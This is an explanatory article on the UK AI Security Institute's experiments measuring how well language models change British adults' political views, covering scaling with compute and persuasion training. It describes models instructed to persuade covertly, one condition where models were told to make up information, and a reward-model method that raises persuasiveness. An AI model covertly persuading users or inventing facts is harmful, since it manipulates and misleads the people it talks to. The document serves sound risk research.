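# The UK AI Security Institute's experiments on AI political persuasion

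## The institute and how a persuasion experiment works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its researchers test advanced AI systems for risks to public safety and national security. Since December 2024, they and university partners have also run a series of randomized survey experiments on political persuasion. In these experiments, tens of thousands of British adults have held text conversations with language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers instructed the models to change participants' minds about a political issue.

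AISI set out its reasons for studying persuasion in *How do AI models persuade?*, its own account of the work. It conceded that there is little evidence so far of anyone using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. But it argued that this may change as the technology advances, and that safeguards should be based on measurements of what makes a model persuasive rather than on guesswork. The researchers worried that if larger models are more persuasive, the few companies and states that control the largest ones will gain an advantage. They also worried that people could run covert influence campaigns from a laptop if a little extra training can make a small, freely available model highly persuasive. Another concern was that models might persuade people by exploiting their personal data or misleading them.

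Most of the evidence comes from three experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), published in *Science* in December 2025 (the Levers study, for short). They had released a preprint that July, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), from the University of Oxford, lists the partners as AISI, the Oxford Internet Institute, the London School of Economics (LSE), Stanford and MIT. Cornell belongs on the list too, because David Rand, one of the senior authors, holds posts at both MIT and Cornell. Kobi Hackenburg, one of the two lead authors, works for AISI and the Oxford Internet Institute; the other, Ben Tappin, is at LSE. The government employed some of the researchers and,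 through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, helped fund the work. The researchers have made the aggregated data and code public, so outsiders can check the analysis, but they withhold the raw conversations for privacy.

### One participant's path

LSE hosts the accepted manuscript of the *Science* article *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, with a long supplement that contains the question wordings, the instructions to the models and the sample sizes. Readers can use these to follow a single participant through the study.

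Participants sign up on Prolific, a website where people complete surveys for pay. They must be adults in the UK and fluent in English. They must first write a few sentences on what they would change about the world and why, and a language model judges whether the answer is coherent. For example, a wish to eradicate malaria passes, but a declaration of love for dogs and cats does not. The consent form tells participants that they may be talking to an AI. They also give their age, gender, education, party and general political leaning.

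The software then draws one political issue for her at random. The first round of conversations in Study 1 used only ten issues, which the researchers took from YouGov polls and chose partly because public support for them was moderate, so opinion could move in either direction. One was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more as a result. All the later conversations drew on a bank of 697 further positions, for a total of 707. *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (LSE, 2025) lists climate change, the cost of living, public sector pay and mortgage rates among the subjects. The researchers built the bank from YouGov's topic list and from positions they had OpenAI's model GPT-4o write, then removed unsuitable ones by hand. They describe the whole set as politically balanced, though by their own classification 49%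 of the positions in the bank leaned towards Labour and 31% towards the Conservatives. The averages therefore describe attempts to move people towards Labour-leaning positions somewhat more often than towards Conservative-leaning ones, but this does not distort the comparison between persuaded and unpersuaded participants, because both groups' issues come from the same bank.

Our participant now rates her assigned position on three scales from 0 to 100: how much she supports the policy, how much she agrees that it would be a bad idea, and how much she agrees that it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the "bad idea" answer so that a high number always means approval. If she answers 40, 70 and 35, the 70 becomes 30, and her starting attitude is the average of 40, 30 and 35, which is 35. She also explains her view in her own words.

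Participants are then randomly assigned to groups. In the first round of Study 1, 75% had a persuasive conversation with a model, 5% read a persuasive message instead, and 20% formed the control group. The study also randomized which model each person talked to, which of eight rhetorical strategies the model followed, and whether it had seen the person's earlier answers. The same conversation can therefore be used to compare models, to compare strategies, and to measure the effect of giving the model personal data.

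The researchers instructed the model to persuade the participant of the position without revealing that goal, or to strengthen her agreement if she already held it. She could stop after two turns and still receive her fixed fee, and the conversation could last at most ten. Participants stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues interpret as a sign of engagement. Afterward, the participant answered the same three questions again, gave reasons for any change, rated the conversation, and read a debrief. In it, the researchers disclosed that an AI had written the messages to persuade her, explained why this use of AI worried them, and reminded her that she could withdraw her answers. Ethics committees at the Oxford Internet Institute and MIT and a review board inside AISI approved the procedure.

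### From group averages to an effect

People's answers drift when they face the same question twice, so the change between a person's first and second answers can't all be counted as persuasion. They have had ten minutes to think, they have just written a paragraph about their own opinion, and few can put a slider in exactly the same spot twice. The control group is there to measure this drift. Its members answered the same questions twice, and in between most of them chatted with an AI about something harmless: dogs, cats, working from home or at the office, iPhones or Android phones, printed or digital books. In Study 1, a minority read a non-political text instead. The control group therefore also spent time at a screen, usually chatting with an AI, but without any attempt at political persuasion.

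Because people are assigned to groups at random, the groups should be alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, such as stubbornness. Any gap between their final answers that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues call this gap the persuasive effect and express it in percentage points (pp), each equal to one step on the 0 to 100 scale.

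An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose that 1,000 people talk to a persuasive model and 1,000 others chat about dogs.

| Group | Average agreement before | Average agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 52 | 62.8 |
| Control | 50 | 51 |

Afterwards the groups stand 11.8 points apart. But the treated group happened to start 2 points higher, and people who start higher tend to finish higher. If each extra point at the start goes with 0.9 of a point at the end, then luck accounts for 1.8 of the 11.8 points and the persuasive effect is 10 pp. The researchers make this correction by fitting a regression of the form

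final attitude = *a* + *b* × starting attitude + *E* × treated,

where "treated" is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the controls, *b* is the 0.9 of the example, and *E* is the persuasive effect. In samples of this size the groups start out almost level, so the correction itself is usually small. Its main use is precision. Most of the spread in people's final answers reflects where they began, and once the regression has accounted for that, a real effect is easier to tell from noise.

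An effect of 10 pp is an average, and very different patterns of change can produce it. All 1,000 treated people might end up 10 points higher than they otherwise would have, or 200 might move by 50 points and the other 800 not at all. It is also possible that 600 gain 20 points, 200 do not move and 200 lose 10. Nor can we tell from the average how many people changed sides. Someone who goes from 45 to 55 has crossed the midpoint, but someone who goes from 20 to 30 is still an opponent, and someone who goes from 80 to 90 was already a supporter. Each participant experiences only one condition, so nobody can know how they would have answered in the other, and the experiment can estimate effects only for groups. The effect within a smaller group can differ greatly from the effect across the whole sample. Excluding the first round of Study 1, persuasive conversations in the Levers study had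 an average effect of 9.4 pp across all participants and 15.2 pp among those who initially disagreed with the position, presumably in part because people already near 100 have little room to rise.

Each estimate also depends partly on chance in who took part, and a 95% confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. For GPT-4o in Study 1, the estimate was 8.43 pp, with an interval from 7.93 to 8.93, so there is little doubt about its rough size. For the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, the estimate was 1.24 pp, with an interval from −0.02 to 2.51. This interval just includes zero, so the model may have had no persuasive effect on average.

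The researchers also preregistered all three experiments, meaning that they filed their analysis plans in a public archive in advance. With 19 models, eight strategies and hundreds of issues, there are thousands of possible comparisons, and some would look impressive by chance. Readers can check the archive to see which ones the researchers had planned. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a group without giving a final answer, including about 11% of those who talked to Qwen1.5-0.5B and 3% of the controls. Uneven dropout can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, since people who put up with a tedious chatbot may differ from those who do not. The researchers therefore reran the analysis assuming that everyone who left had not changed their mind. GPT-4o's effect in Study 1 fell from 8.43 to 8.15 pp, and the main conclusions did not change.

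### How many people took part

The three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and tested 19 models. The smallest could run on a laptop, while GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and Grok-3 from xAI were among the most advanced available at the time.

| | Dates | Participants with a final answer | Persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 4 December 2024 to 12 January 2025 | 29,560 | 47,799 |
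| Study 2 | 7 March to 10 April 2025 | 27,605 | 26,190 |
| Study 3 | 17 April to 9 May 2025 | 19,812 | 17,834 |
| Total | | 76,977 | 91,823 |

There are more conversations than participants because most people in Study 1 had two, the second always with GPT-4o and on a new issue.

The Levers study tested 42,357 distinct people, counted by Prolific account, according to the methods section of Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* article. The article's abstract gives a larger figure, "76,977 participants", which the University of Oxford reported as nearly 77,000 and AISI as over 76,000. That figure is the sum of the three studies, and it counts many people more than once because they completed more than one study.

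The paper does not discuss one consequence of this difference. If each account entered a given study only once, about 34,600 of the 47,400 entries in Studies 2 and 3, or nearly three in four, came from people who had already been through an earlier study. Those people had read the debrief and knew that the chatbot might be trying to change their minds. The comparison with the control group remains fair, because the controls were just as experienced. There is also no sign that familiarity weakened the effect. The same version of GPT-4o produced effects of 8.43 pp in Study 1, 8.45 in Study 2 and 8.62 in Study 3, though this is not a clean test because the set of issues changed after Study 1. A separate objection is that people who answer surveys for money may not resemble the wider public.

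### Conversation against a written message

Campaigns can already send voters machine-written text, so the researchers first checked whether conversation persuades people more than a written message does. In Study 1 some participants read a single message of about 200 words by GPT-4o, and in Study 3 some read one by GPT-4.5. These messages moved readers by 6.1 and 6.9 pp respectively, relative to the control group. Conversation moved participants further than the written message did, by an additional 2.94 pp for GPT-4o (95% interval 1.45 to 4.43) and 3.60 pp for GPT-4.5 (2.55 to 4.65).

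Hackenburg and colleagues also express these gains as percentages, 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The 52% matches the published effects, but the 41% does not, because 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy, so the differences in percentage points are safer to use.

The researchers consider the result conclusive and note that it contrasts sharply with recent smaller studies. The finding about the immediate effect of the two formats is solid, since two experiments with different models and different issues produced it. It is less clear why conversation is more persuasive. Participants who talked to GPT-4o in the first round of Study 1 received nine messages from it on average, and spent far longer on the subject than it takes to read 200 words. The advantage might come from the model's ability to answer a person's actual objections, or simply from the greater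 amount of argument. Neither study included a written message as long as a typical conversation, which would have been needed to separate these explanations. The instructions also differed. In conversation, the models followed one of eight strategies, some of which worked worse than a plain request to be persuasive, while the written messages came from a plain request alone.

The researchers asked participants in Study 1 for their opinions again a month later, and the supplement gives the results for both formats. The people who had talked to GPT-4o were then 3.17 pp above the control group, and those who had read its 200-word message were 3.00 pp above it, so conversation had lost almost all of its advantage. The group of readers was fairly small, about 1,500 people at the outset, and the interval around their result runs from 1.51 to 4.50 pp, so conversation may well have kept an advantage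 of about a point that the study could not detect. But the drop in the advantage was statistically significant, and the researchers do not mention it in the article's main text, where they report that conversation was more persuasive and that its effect lasted.

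## Does a larger model persuade more?

A language model's size can mean either its number of parameters (the internal values that change as the model learns) or the amount of computation used to train it. The two usually rise together, and larger models perform better on many tasks. AISI's worry about who controls the largest models depends on whether persuasion is one of those tasks.

### The earlier experiment with single messages

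The first large test came before AISI's experiments and used written messages rather than conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US policy issues, or three per model per issue. *PNAS* published the study in 2025 as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. None of its six authors listed AISI as an affiliation, but three of them, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and Helen Margetts, later worked on the Levers study.

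In April and May 2024, the researchers asked 25,982 American adults how far they agreed with one of the ten positions. A control group answered without reading anything. The others first read a message of roughly 150 to 250 words, written either by a model or by a human researcher. The models ranged from one with about 70 million parameters, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then the leading commercial systems. The companies had not disclosed the size of those two, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. Their results barely changed when they assumed a trillion or more.

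A message from a model of average size in the sample, 37.9 billion parameters, moved readers by 5.77 pp. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, which is about a 2.7-fold increase in size, went with a further 1.26 pp (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87). That is about 0.9 pp for each doubling in size and 2.9 pp for each tenfold increase.

To find out why larger models did better, the researchers scored the messages for length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language. None of these reliably predicted persuasiveness, but a score out of three that they called task completion did. It measured whether the message was legible, kept to the topic and argued for the right side. Models that averaged two or less persuaded nobody, by the researchers' estimate. Once they adjusted for this score, the link between size and persuasion shrank towards zero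 and was no longer statistically significant. Bocconi University, where one of the authors worked, explained that a model that can already write a readable and relevant 200-word argument gains little from being bigger. Since the leading models already had perfect scores, the researchers expected persuasion by single messages to level off soon, at around 12 pp for models without special training in persuasion.

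This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not preregistered the analysis. Their fitted line predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters should be 4.7 pp more persuasive than one with 7 billion. Yet when they compared individual models, neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. That model may have been unusually persuasive for its size, or persuasiveness may rise until models can write coherently and then flatten, as the task-completion explanation suggests. The researchers also tried curved lines, which fitted no better than the logarithmic one, so the data do not settle the matter. The abstract of the *PNAS* version drops the phrase "log scaling law" and keeps the more cautious finding of sharply diminishing returns.

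### Separating size from training

In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same question about conversations. They measured size by effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. For an open model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments ("tokens") in the training data. Qwen1.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, took about 7 × 10²¹ operations. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, some 64,000 times as many. The analysis covered 17 models across this range, none of them trained specifically to persuade.

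After pre-training, a model can continue a text but converses poorly, so developers post-train it to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to a certain tone. Each company has its own post-training methods and discloses little about them. If a company's larger model persuades people better than a rival's smaller one, the reason could be its size, its post-training or both.

The researchers trained ten open models on the same 100,000 general conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. These models came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, which others can download and retrain. Differences between the ten should therefore come mostly from pre-training. The other seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, kept their developers' post-training.

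Without this precaution, a difference in post-training could easily be mistaken for an effect of model size. Qwen1.5-72B had a persuasive effect of 6.26 percentage points after the researchers' uniform chat training, while Alibaba's own chat version of the same pre-trained model had an effect of 8.68 points.

The researchers then plotted each model's persuasive effect against the base-10 logarithm of its effective compute and fitted a straight line, allowing the overall level of persuasion to differ between the three experiments. The slope of the line is the gain in persuasion associated with a tenfold increase in compute.

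| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | +1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Ten with uniform chat training | +1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Seven with developers' own post-training | +0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

These are Bayesian intervals, so given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true slope lies inside. The researchers preregistered the analysis of all 17 models and added the other two analyses later. The results did not change materially when they counted people who dropped out as unmoved, or when they weighted the sample to match the UK census by age, sex and education.

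The result for the uniformly trained models is the best evidence that larger models persuade more. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an effect of 5.24 percentage points in Study 1 and 5.92 in Study 2, while the version with 405 billion had effects of 8.70 and 8.10. An 8-billion-parameter model can already write a coherent argument on the right topic, which suggests that larger models gain from more than basic coherence.

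Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that model size could increase persuasion more in conversation than in single messages, but the evidence is weak. In a simple linear fit to the seven uniformly trained Qwen models, persuasion rises by about 2.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, the same slope as in the earlier experiment with messages. The two experiments used different countries, issues and sets of models, so the match may be a coincidence, but it does not support a steeper slope for conversation.

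The result for the seven developer-trained models is much harder to interpret. The interval for their slope, −1.18 to 1.85, is compatible both with no benefit from size and with the slope of the uniformly trained models. When the researchers compared the two slopes directly, they found a difference of 1.39 pp, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72, which is some evidence that the slopes differ. That could be because size matters less among advanced models, or because differences in post-training obscure its effect.

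Across successive commercial models, size and persuasiveness are only loosely connected. The table gives each model's compute as an estimated multiple of GPT-3.5's.

| Model | Estimated compute relative to GPT-3.5 | Persuasive effect, Study 2 | Persuasive effect, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 8.5 pp | not tested |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 15 | 8.5 pp | 8.6 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 15 | not tested | 11.8 pp |
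| GPT-4.5 | 81 | 11.4 pp | 10.5 pp |
| Grok-3 | 180 | not tested | 9.1 pp |

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was no more persuasive than GPT-3.5, despite having fifteen times the compute. Grok-3, the largest model in the study by this measure, was significantly less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which had less than a tenth of its compute. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size but differ by about 3 percentage points in persuasiveness, a gap the researchers attribute to post-training.

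### Why a straight line means diminishing returns

The fitted line for all 17 models has the form

persuasive effect = *a* + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute),

where *a* is a constant. On a logarithmic axis, the steps from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 are equally long, and each adds the same 1.59 pp. But they are far from equally expensive. If the largest current model takes one unit of compute, the step to ten units costs nine more units and the step from ten to a hundred costs another ninety. The average gain is about 0.18 pp per extra unit in the first step and 0.018 pp in the second. The line therefore looks steady on the researchers' chart, while each additional unit of compute buys less persuasion than the one before.

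Hackenburg and colleagues use the line to estimate how persuasive larger models might be. They start from 10.6 percentage points, their figure for the persuasive effect of a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time).

| Pre-training compute | Gain over the baseline | Projected persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model of the study | none | 10.6 pp |
| 10 times as much | +1.59 pp | 12.2 pp |
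| 100 times as much | +3.19 pp | 13.8 pp |

Ten times the compute would make a model 15% more persuasive, and a hundred times would make it 30% more persuasive. Doubling the compute would add 0.48 percentage points. To gain 5 percentage points from size alone, a developer would need about 1,400 times the compute, assuming the trend continued that far.

The researchers point out that even the hundredfold increase would add less than the 3.50 pp gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. The University of Oxford accordingly announced that model size is not the main driver of persuasion. This may well be right for the next few years, since a company can change a model's post-training in months, whereas a hundredfold increase in compute is a huge undertaking. But size matters a great deal to somebody choosing between a tiny model and a large one. Among the models with uniform chat training in Study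 1, the persuasive effect rose from 1.24 pp for the smallest to 8.70 pp for the largest, a difference of almost 7.5 pp, or about twice the gap between the versions of GPT-4o.

### How far to trust the projection

Counting only the uncertainty in the slope, a hundredfold increase in compute could give a gain of about 2.1 to 4.3 pp. The choice of slope matters more. The researchers use the slope for all 17 models, but their projection concerns frontier models, which come with their developers' own post-training. The slope for that group would give a gain of only 0.6 pp, with an interval from a loss of 2.4 pp to a gain of 3.7 pp. The slope for uniformly trained models would give a gain of 3.7 pp. There is a case for using each of these slopes. The pooled slope draws on the most data, but it mixes models whose post-training the researchers controlled with models where they could not control it.

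The compute figures for the closed models are another weak point, because the developers have not published them. Most are outside estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization. For GPT-4.5, the researchers multiplied Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, because industry insiders had remarked that the newer model took about ten times the compute. A logarithmic axis reduces the effect of such errors. If the true figure is half the estimate, the model moves by only 0.3 of a tenfold step. The line for all 17 models spans almost five such steps, so misplacing a few models would change it little. The seven developer-trained models span only about two and a half steps, and the upper end of their range depends on the estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Wrong estimates there could change the slope noticeably.

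Even if the figures for model size were correct, the small number of models would still be a problem. Four of the seven developer-trained models came from OpenAI, two from Alibaba and one from xAI. Thousands of participants talked with GPT-4.5, so the researchers know quite precisely how persuasive it was. But each model counts as roughly one observation when estimating the effect of size, so adding participants cannot make up for the lack of models.

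It is also uncertain whether the line is straight. The researchers compared it with a flexible curve by leaving out each result in turn and checking which of the two predicted it better. Across all 17 models, they did about equally well. For the ten uniformly trained models, the curve did better, though not by enough for the researchers to prefer it. The effect may flatten as models grow. In Study 1, it rose by about 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in compute between the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but by only about 1 pp per tenfold increase between those with 70 and 405 billion. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be chance. If the flattening is real, the projection for much larger models is too high.

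Effective compute counts only pre-training, so two models can have the same figure even if one had far more post-training. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the study doesn't establish that later ones follow the same trend. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that size may have mattered more in earlier generations and that new designs could make it matter more again.

### What newer models add

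More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), or the expert study, tested AI models against human persuaders. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of GPT-4o. In Studies 1 and 2, the AI models together had an average persuasive effect of 13.9 pp. This is 3.3 pp above the baseline in the Levers study and almost exactly what the projection gives for a hundredfold increase in compute.

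The two studies prompted their models differently, so this should not be taken as confirmation. The Levers results average over all eight rhetorical strategies, including the weak ones. In the expert study, the models all used the strategy that had worked best, the information prompt, which tells the model to persuade mainly with facts and evidence. For the frontier models of 2025, in Study 3 of the Levers study, conversations with the information prompt left participants about 3 pp higher than the average across all eight strategies. Adding 3 pp to the baseline of 10.6 pp gives 13.6 pp, so the prompt could account for nearly the whole difference even if the models had not improved.

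This does not show that the models failed to improve either, because the studies also differed in other ways. The expert study used ten issues, while Study 3 of the Levers study drew on nearly 700. Elite competitive debaters had chosen the ten by voting for the issues they expected to argue most persuasively. Conversations in the expert study lasted a median of 14 minutes, compared with an average of nine in the Levers study. Any of these differences could raise or lower the effect by a point or more.

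The results for individual models avoid some of these problems, since all the models had the same kind of prompt and argued about the same issues. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer. The results are useful for ranking the models, but they do not show whether size made the difference. The companies do not publish the compute behind these systems, and each used its own post-training, as with the seven commercial models in the Levers study. GPT-4o is not a fixed point of comparison between the two studies either, because its persuasiveness changed so much from one version to the next. A proper test of the projection would compare several sizes of a recent model, using the same post-training, issues and prompt for each.

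## Training a model to persuade

Developers post-train chatbots mainly to make them useful and pleasant to talk to, so any change in their persuasiveness may be a by-product. In Study 2 of the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately trained models to persuade, which they call persuasion post-training. They wanted to know how much this training increases persuasiveness and whether it can turn a small open model into a strong persuader. The training data came from Study 1, which had produced tens of thousands of conversations, each with a measure of how far the participant's opinion had moved.

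### Two ways to learn from past conversations

One method was supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen examples so that it learns to imitate them. The examples were about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from Study 1. To select them, the researchers first discarded all conversations with the six weakest models, which had moved people less than a single written message from GPT-4o. They then predicted each participant's final answer from their starting attitude, the issue, and traits such as age, party and trust in AI, because people who already agree have little room to rise and some issues are easier to argue than others. They kept the quarter of conversations in which participants ended furthest above the prediction. For example, a conversation was a good candidate if the participant was predicted to finish at 58 but finished at 75.

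The other method leaves the persuading model unchanged and adds a reward model, a second model that chooses which reply to send. The researchers built the reward model from GPT-4o and trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict from an unfinished conversation how persuasive it would be by the end. At each turn, the persuading model drafted 12 replies, or 20 in Study 3. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring reply.

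Suppose a participant opposes the net zero target because her heating bill has doubled. One draft reply might sympathize and change the subject to flooding, while another might give figures on how much insulation saves. The reward model scores each draft based on what kinds of replies came before large shifts of opinion in Study 1, with no human instruction about which approach is better.

The researchers describe all 56,283 conversations as persuasive, but Study 1 produced only 47,799 persuasive conversations with a final answer. The training set probably also included harmless chats from the control group.

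### Testing the methods separately and together

The researchers applied both methods to two Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. They prepared four versions of each: one with only the general chat training, one with fine-tuning, one with the reward model, and one with both. They then randomly assigned 19,337 participants to the eight versions. The table gives each version's persuasive effect in percentage points.

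| Model | Neither method | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

This two-by-two design lets the researchers use every conversation to measure the effects of both methods. They measure the reward model's effect by comparing everyone whose chatbot used it with everyone whose chatbot did not, whether or not the chatbot was fine-tuned. They then regroup the same people by whether their chatbot was fine-tuned to measure the effect of fine-tuning. They can also check for an interaction, meaning that one method works better or worse when combined with the other.

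Across both Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 pp (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75) to a baseline of 7.3 pp, an improvement of nearly a third. Fine-tuning added only 0.26 pp (−0.17 to 0.69), so it may have added nothing. The two methods did not interact significantly. With the large Llama, for example, the reward model added 2.12 pp both with and without fine-tuning. The reward model's gain was still 2.22 pp when the researchers assumed that everyone who left early had not changed their views.

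The large Llama's starting figure of 7.64 is lower than the 8.10 the researchers report for it elsewhere in Study 2. The higher figure appears to include a separate group of 2,801 participants. With this group, the researchers instructed the model to argue from information and, in most cases, to make some of it up.

### Why fine-tuning may have failed

This may be partly because the examples were less good than they looked. A participant who finishes 17 points above the prediction may have heard an excellent argument, but she may also have been unusually open to persuasion or careless with the slider. The top quarter of conversations includes all of these cases, so a model trained to imitate them copies many ordinary conversations along with the good ones. The reward model learned from the same noisy results, but its training data also included failed conversations, which could have helped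 it learn what distinguished the successful ones.

The comparison was also slightly unfair to fine-tuning. According to the supplement, the researchers gave the other Llama versions one of the eight rhetorical strategies at random but gave the fine-tuned versions none. In Study 2, conversations under the eight strategies ended about half a point higher on average than conversations under the plain request to be persuasive. If the fine-tuned models lost that half point by going without a strategy, the true benefit of fine-tuning was closer to 0.7 pp than to 0.26 pp. That would still be far below the benefit of the reward model. The reward model's estimate does not have this problem, because the models with and without it had the same kind of instructions at each level of fine-tuning.

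It also means that no participant talked to a fine-tuned model with the information prompt, the most successful of the eight strategies, so the experiment cannot rule out that this combination would have done well.

### Where the figure of 51% comes from

According to the abstract of the *Science* article, post-training raised persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". The abstract doesn't specify the comparison, but the figure matches the result for the small Llama, whose persuasive effect was 5.93 percentage points without the reward model and 8.97 with it.

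| Models | Effect without reward model | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 5.93 pp | +3.04 pp | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, not fine-tuned | 7.64 pp | +2.12 pp | 28% |
| Both Llama models, with and without fine-tuning | 7.3 pp | +2.32 pp | 32% |
| Commercial models, Studies 2 and 3 | 9.8 pp | +0.63 pp | 6% |

The 51% increase is large partly because the small Llama started from a low base. The same 3.04 pp gain would have improved the most persuasive commercial model in Study 3 by only 26%. The gain is also less certain than the pooled one, because only about 1,600 people talked to each version of the small model. Judging by the published standard errors, the true gain could be about a percentage point higher or lower.

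The increase of up to 51% in persuasiveness came from the reward model alone, and supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect. When the University of Oxford announced the results, it attributed the increase to "supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling" together.

With the reward model, the small Llama was more persuasive than the large Llama without one, even though the large model had taken about 50 times as much compute to pre-train. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues describe the small model as at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In Study 2, the small Llama had an effect of 8.97 pp (interval 8.06 to 9.88), and that version of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.55 pp (interval 7.30 to 9.79). The data suggest that the two were about equally persuasive, but either could be ahead by a point.

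GPT-4.5 was more persuasive than GPT-4o in the same experiment, however, with an effect of 11.44 pp, about 2.5 pp more than the improved Llama. Kobi Hackenburg told the University of Oxford that very small models can be fine-tuned to match "massive, proprietary AI systems". This is true of the GPT-4o of August 2024 but not of the best systems in the study. The improvement also came from the reward model rather than from fine-tuning in the narrow sense.

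### A smaller gain for commercial models

Many commercial models are closed, so outsiders cannot fine-tune them as they can open models. But a reward model only chooses among drafts, so the researchers could use theirs with any model that would generate several. In Study 2, the reward model had no detectable effect on the commercial models' persuasiveness on average (−0.08 pp, interval −1.05 to 0.88). In Study 3, where far more participants talked to such models, it added 0.80 pp (0.33 to 1.26). Weighting the two results by precision, the researchers estimate an average gain of 0.63 pp on a baseline of 9.8 pp.

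| Model in Study 3 | Without reward model | With reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.62 pp | 8.89 pp | +0.27 pp |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 pp | 9.66 pp | +0.61 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 pp | 11.78 pp | +1.27 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 pp | 12.74 pp | +0.98 pp |

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models give more consistent answers, so that the reward model has less to choose from. A little statistics shows why this would matter. If the scores of a model's drafts follow a bell curve, the best of 12 lies on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The benefit of choosing is therefore roughly

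gain = 1.6 × spread of the drafts × accuracy of the scores,

where "spread" is how much the drafts really differ in persuasiveness and "accuracy" is the correlation between the scores and that persuasiveness. If a model's drafts differ half as much, choosing the best of them gains half as much. If they are all nearly the same, even a perfect judge can't gain anything. The formula also shows why more drafts help only slowly: going from 12 to 20 raises the expected gain by about 15%. The larger number of drafts in Study 3 is therefore unlikely to explain why the reward model worked there and not in Study 2. The interval from Study 2 includes a gain of 0.80 pp, so the two results may differ only by chance.

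Two other explanations fit the data less well. GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o were the most persuasive models in Study 3 and had the largest gains, which is evidence against the idea that strong persuaders have little room to improve. The reward model improved the August 2024 version of GPT-4o least, even though that version supplied about two-thirds of the persuasive conversations in Study 1. This is evidence against the idea that the reward model scored unfamiliar models badly. Neither explanation can be ruled out, because each model's gain has a margin of error of nearly a point.

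The researchers think their results understate how well a reward model could work. Theirs chose among drafts that all followed the same rhetorical strategy, so it could pick the best storytelling draft, for example, but could not choose one based on facts instead. They designed it this way to separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of the strategies. A reward model that could also choose between strategies would have more varied drafts to pick from and could probably do better, but the researchers did not test one.

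### The two versions of GPT-4o

The largest effect of post-training on a leading model came from OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4o. In Study 3, the researchers randomly assigned about 10,600 people to the version of GPT-4o from 6 August 2024 or the one from 27 March 2025. The newer version was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive (95% interval 2.91 to 4.09). The researchers compared this gap with the 3.19-point gain they projected from 100 times the compute.

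The 3.50 pp figure, however, combines conversations with and without the researchers' reward model, while their compute projection uses only models without it. For the two versions of GPT-4o as OpenAI supplied them, the gap was 3.15 pp (2.32 to 3.99). On this like-for-like comparison, the update increased persuasion by about as much as the projected effect of a hundredfold increase in compute, which is still striking for less than eight months of changes to an existing product.

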